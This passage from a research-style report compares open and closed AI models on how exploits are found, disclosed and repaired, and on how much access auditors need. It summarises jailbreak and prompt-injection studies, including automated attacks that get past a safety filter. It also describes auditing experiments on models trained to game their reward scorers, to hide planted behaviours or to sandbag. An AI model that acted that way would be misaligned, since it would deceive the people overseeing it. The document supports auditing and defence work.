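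KataGo's developers plan to stop accepting training games from older versions of the software, so the volunteers who generate those games will have to upgrade to keep contributing. The developers can't make people upgrade if they only play against the program or use it to analyse their games. The June 2022 network, which loses 97% of its games to the original adversary, was still available to download when Tseng and colleagues wrote their paper.

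Someone who never updates may be vulnerable both to attacks that the developers have since fixed and to many newer ones. The adversaries in the nine-round experiment could generally beat earlier versions of KataGo as well as the one they had trained against, and the May 2024 attacker also beat older KataGo networks.

However, many people use open models through a service that can update the model for them, so how quickly a fix reaches them depends on who runs the model as well as on whether its weights are public. AI Sensei, which analyses Go games for paying members, announced in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had moved its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network about a week after the network's release. This upgrade was for strength, but a security fix could reach members in the same way.

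An open release also lets outsiders check a repair. The results in this section were possible because anyone could download the repaired networks and attack them. If KataGo had been a closed service, its owner could have trained it against the original adversary, seen that adversary lose 50 games in a row and announced that the problem was solved. Outsiders would have needed the owner's permission, or an enormous number of games, to find out that it wasn't. Attackers can also use a downloaded copy to check privately whether an exploit still works before they use it on anyone.

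KataGo may give too favourable a picture of open repair. The people who attacked it wanted to help, and its developers were still training it when the reports arrived. A company that has moved on to its next model may never repair the old one. Some evidence also suggests that closed systems become harder to break over time. AISI's testers needed far longer to find a universal jailbreak in the later of the two systems they compared, though their tests don't show how much of the improvement depended on keeping the weights private.

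### What researchers publish

In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often reports it privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works best when one organisation can fix the flaw and the fix reaches most users. With an open model, the developer can release a better version, but nobody can privately notify everyone who runs the old one.

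Researchers who study attacks on AI differ in what they release. Zou and colleagues warned the affected companies and then published their method. The companies had time to block particular suffixes, but once the method was published, anyone with an open model could use it to make new ones.

Wang and colleagues published their code and many of their Go games, and supplied game records for KataGo's training. The risk was low because the main victims would be people whose bots lost games.

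Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the 2026 prompt-injection competition, gave different groups different parts of their data:

| Who received it | What they received |
|---|---|
| AI companies that took part | Successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British and American government AI institutes | All the competition data |
| The public | The testing software without the attacks, and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had worked on no closed model |

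They offered to test other people's models on the full collection of attacks and described the most widely effective techniques only in general terms to prevent misuse.

This arrangement protects users of closed models better than it protects users of Qwen. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, isn't among the partners the paper names, and a company running its own copy would have to learn about the 95 attacks from the public release. The extra danger is probably small, because Qwen was one of the easiest models to attack and an attacker could find their own attacks.

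Sharing the attacks won't exhaust the supply of new ones. Participants kept finding successful attacks on each model at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition. The organisers expect any fixed collection to become outdated as models and attacks change, so they plan to repeat the competition every few months with new scenarios.

*Claudini* released all the attack algorithms its AI agents wrote, along with the code for testing them. The paper argues that the release has little potential for serious misuse, because the algorithms aren't a dramatic advance on earlier jailbreaks and need the target's gradients. It also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy would mainly help attackers who find them independently.

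These algorithms need gradients, so attackers can't use them directly on closed models, but they can use them on open ones, and some products combine the two. In another of the project's experiments, the agents attacked gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks messages for unsafe content. On 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, their best algorithm got past the filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method. If a company put this filter in front of a closed model, an attacker would have the filter's gradients but would still have to get the closed model to answer.

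Almost anyone can copy a published attack, but a developer can usually train against it or block it, as KataGo's developers did with the original adversary. A published search algorithm takes more skill and computing power to use, but it can produce new attacks after each repair. Developers can also use it to test a repair before releasing it, and *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand at least this kind of automated attack.

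## Release decisions and access for outside evaluators

A developer that finishes a model has to decide whether to publish the weights and, if it keeps them private, how much to show the outside evaluators who check the model for flaws. Both decisions depend partly on how much faster people find flaws when they can see more of the model.

### What official texts say about exploits

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. They add that these vulnerabilities are harder to find by running the closed model alone, because its provider can control and monitor what users do.

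This explanation depends on private, unlimited queries rather than gradients, so it covers attackers like those who targeted KataGo without computing gradients. The word "similar" also matters, because attacks often carry over from an open model to private versions fine-tuned from it, but the prompt injections that beat Qwen almost never worked on Claude. The paper's section on open weights gives no figure for how much time an attacker saves or how often a flaw carries over. In their paper on managing open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

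Bengio and colleagues say the developer of an open model can't guarantee that users will install a fix. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not someone who already has a copy. Like NTIA, Bengio and colleagues think wider testing makes it more likely, but not certain, that harmful flaws will be found.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially, document the tests, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, whether or not they publish the weights. Neither article specifies whether testers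 should see the weights or requires developers to check whether attacks on their models also work on other companies' models.

Private weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could search a stolen model for exploits as freely as a downloaded one. But the owner would still run the service customers use and could keep repairing it, so the stolen copy would gradually match the target less closely.

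### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep a model private or offer it through a website, an API, or an API that allows fine-tuning. It can also publish the weights, with or without the training code and data. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups. Casper and colleagues point out that partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before the weights are public.

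These steps have different effects on the search for exploits, their transfer to other systems and their repair:

| Step | Search speed | Transfer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| API trial before the weights are public | Prevents white-box searches until release | Shows whether known attacks work on the new model | One fix reaches every user during the trial |
| White-box testing by auditors before release | Doesn't slow later attackers | Can show whether attacks developed on the model work elsewhere | The developer can retrain before anyone has a copy |
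| Publishing weights without checkpoints or training code | Removes some shortcuts | Probably little effect | Makes it harder for outsiders to study repairs |

Staged release therefore helps mainly by letting developers fix flaws before the weights are out. After that, an attacker can search for exploits as fast as if there had been no trial.

An API trial also finds only some kinds of weakness. A few weeks of use would probably reveal weaknesses like OpenAI Five's trouble with split-pushing, but not ones like KataGo's cyclic weakness, which took a trained adversary to exploit.

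Before publishing a model, developers could test directly whether attacks on it transfer to closed models. They could develop the attacks with white-box methods, try them on closed models with the owners' permission, and compare the results with those of attacks developed on models that are already public. If the new attacks do no better, the release adds little to the danger for other companies. Qwen3-VL would have passed this test for altered pictures, since attacks developed on its predecessor transferred almost as well.

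Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before a release, which lets them use the methods that attackers will have later. KataGo's history suggests that auditors should also test the model again after each repair, with a new or retrained attack, and report how much computation they used.

Auditors of an open model also have to consider how users will modify their own copies. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the security group FAR.AI built TamperBench, a standard set of tests for such modifications. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the team could modify all 21 open-weight models it tested to get past their safety training. Testing the unmodified model for prompt injections is still worthwhile, because firms that build products on it will want to keep its defences.

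### The case for showing evaluators more

Closed models raise the second question, which is how much outside evaluators need to see. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues observe that, as far as the public knew, developers of leading private models had given voluntary outside auditors only black-box access and some documentation. They argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit:

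1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors find what they think to look for, and can miss unusual failures such as jailbreaks or backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).
2. Auditors can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, for example, they can't tell whether the model behind it would have refused.
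3. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.
4. With the weights, auditors can use gradient attacks, study the mechanism behind a failure and fine-tune the model to uncover abilities it doesn't normally show.
5. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results help auditors decide where to look. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access.

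The need for gradients is a weaker reason to give evaluators white-box access to language models than to image classifiers. But however good black-box attacks become, evaluators still need access to more than a model's outputs to fine-tune it or examine its internal mechanisms.

Casper and colleagues also propose ways to give auditors white-box access without letting the weights leak. Under "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any computation on the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy its parameters. Developers could also provide secure rooms and rely on legal agreements, as other industries do. Auditors would then have the gradients and activations that come with an open release, but wouldn't keep a copy of the weights, which is what makes an open release irreversible.

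### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) weigh companies' desire to protect trade secrets, the security and privacy risks that deeper access can create, and auditors' limited money and expertise. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the system.

The main argument for black-box tests is that they give more conclusive evidence. If a hiring program gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the auditor can attribute that result to the program with certainty. A flaw in its training data is less conclusive, because the finished program may not have learned from it. Black-box tests also work on systems with different designs and remain usable after retraining. They are relatively cheap to repeat, and auditors can run them on hypothetical cases before anyone uses the system.

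Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides how often they are willing to be wrong. They can then use statistics to work out how much evidence they need to overturn the presumption.

A simple calculation shows where this approach runs into difficulty. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs that an auditor draws at random. The chance that n independent tests all miss the failure is:

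(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, an auditor needs about 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is 300 tests if the model fails on 1% of inputs, but three million if it fails on one in a million. Random tests are therefore well suited to measuring common problems such as bias, but not to finding exploits. An attacker who finds a rare failing input can use it repeatedly, so even very rare failures matter. Auditors have to search for such inputs, and the value of further access depends on how much it helps that search.

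The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues object to audits with *only* black-box access, while Cen and Alur object to audits with less than that. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They recommend adding other information where necessary, including output probabilities and access to related open models. However, they think auditors seldom need everything that went into a system, and that audits tailored to each system's internals would be hard to use widely.

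### Auditors hunting for planted flaws

Researchers have tested the value of access by planting a flaw in a model, such as a habit or an objective, and asking auditors to find it. The auditors have to discover what the model tends to do, whereas someone searching for an exploit needs an input that makes the model fail. Even so, these experiments compare kinds of access, which few studies of attacks do.

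#### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four identified it.

The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This result supports the view that auditors need more than black-box access, but it doesn't show that they need the weights, because the three teams may have succeeded thanks to the training data. Only one team had black-box access, so its failure could also be due to a difference in skill or luck.

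#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

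The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every test and had one extra tool in most of them. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
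| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Answering from a fixed opening, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three black-box methods in the table did no better than ordinary chat. The helper wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, whereas the agent often ignored a tool or used it badly. The agent never tried using the model to continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could.

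How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. They planted behaviours using either documents describing them or example conversations. To stop the model from confessing, they trained it on evasive answers, and in some cases also penalised it for confessing. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and evasive answers alone. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and evasive answers alone. They lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models penalised for confessing, whether those had been trained with documents or conversations.

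Even where reading a model's internals helped, prompting could help as much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, which ordinary chat revealed in one of 16 runs. A tool that picks out recognisable features in the model's activations revealed it in eight runs, and another that describes activations in words revealed it in 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper revealed it in 15.

*AuditBench* is good evidence that an auditor with the weights can do worse than one with well-designed prompts, but weaker evidence against giving auditors the weights. None of its white-box tools used gradients to search for prompts or fine-tuned the target, which are two of the main uses Casper and colleagues had in mind for the weights. The investigator was also a small model that had trouble interpreting noisy results, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

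The black-box tools also needed more control than an ordinary chat service allows. To make a model continue raw text or write the user's next message, the auditor has to remove or change the hidden markers that separate the speakers. A company can offer this control without revealing the weights, but an evaluator with only a customer account may not get it.

#### Models that hide what they can do

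Fine-tuning was more useful in a game that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which performed worse on tests than they could, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. It got two right in a further 80 hours, when it was allowed to train the models.

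The final score is weak evidence for the value of fine-tuning, because two out of five is still worse than guessing and the team had already studied the same models for 160 hours. The individual tests are more informative. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, which is why the team still misidentified some of them. For an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, restoring its ability may matter more than determining whether it was hiding any.

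Reading activations also gave mixed results. On many tests, simple classifiers trained on the activations flagged one deceptive model that the black-box methods had missed. But the classifiers also raised false alarms, because the team that made the models had given some of the honest ones odd habits, such as using double negatives. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so they don't estimate how reliable any method would be elsewhere.

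#### Small medical networks

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) kept the auditor and its computing tool the same and varied only whether the auditor could see the weights. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, and the targets were small networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers planted an unexpected relationship in some of the data, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

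GPT-6 Astra could write and run calculations using the network's weights in the white-box condition, but only the network's predictions in the black-box condition. It found the planted relationship in all 27 white-box runs and all 12 black-box runs, and the black-box descriptions were just as accurate.

In another test, the researchers trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without. On a network trained on complete records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights. Without a calculator, it struggled to interpret larger networks even when it had all the weights.

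For these networks, being able to run many experiments clearly mattered more than seeing the weights. Liu and Yang mention another study in which an auditor with limited queries and no calculator did worse than one that could read the weights. They think the budget for queries and computation explains the difference.

But the largest of their networks had 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, while the language model in *AuditBench* has nearly two million times as many weights and accepts any text. A few thousand well-chosen queries can map most of what a smooth function of 20 numbers does, but not how a language model will respond to every possible prompt. The planted relationships also affected many patients, whereas an exploit may depend on one strange input. The result is a good reason to allow auditors many queries, but not to assume that black-box access is enough for a large model.

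Repairing a network, however, requires access to its weights. When Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to correct the biased network, it only partly succeeded, and a short program they had written did slightly better. An outside evaluator can usually leave repairs to the developer, who already has the weights.

### What companies now grant

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools. METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require some redactions.

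Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to share their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have described their assignments:

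- Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will check whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, including while OpenAI's staff use the models internally. The agreement allows Apollo to explain the limits of its access publicly.
- Transluce will work on site for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring.

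OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the work, but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

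#### Does this include the weights?

An evaluator with "employee-like" or "embedded" access may not be able to read a model's weights or activations. An AI company can restrict who handles the weights even among its own staff, and many internal tools can be used without seeing the weights. Much of the new access is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box. Transluce, for instance, mainly needs OpenAI's tests and their results for its assignment.

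Goodfire is the assessor most likely to need access to the model's internals, because it specialises in interpreting activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used its tools for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Goodfire's involvement suggests that OpenAI may allow some access of this kind, but that is an inference from Goodfire's speciality. To compare these programmes with white-box audits, readers would need to know whether evaluators can compute gradients, record activations and fine-tune a copy of the model, and how many queries they can run.

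For some risks, access earlier in development may be more valuable than access to the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model can't catch problems that arise while a company is training it or using it internally. Apollo also notes that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Evaluators couldn't find a gap in that monitoring from the weights, or even from unlimited queries.

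Deeper access can also make an evaluator's conclusions harder for others to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.
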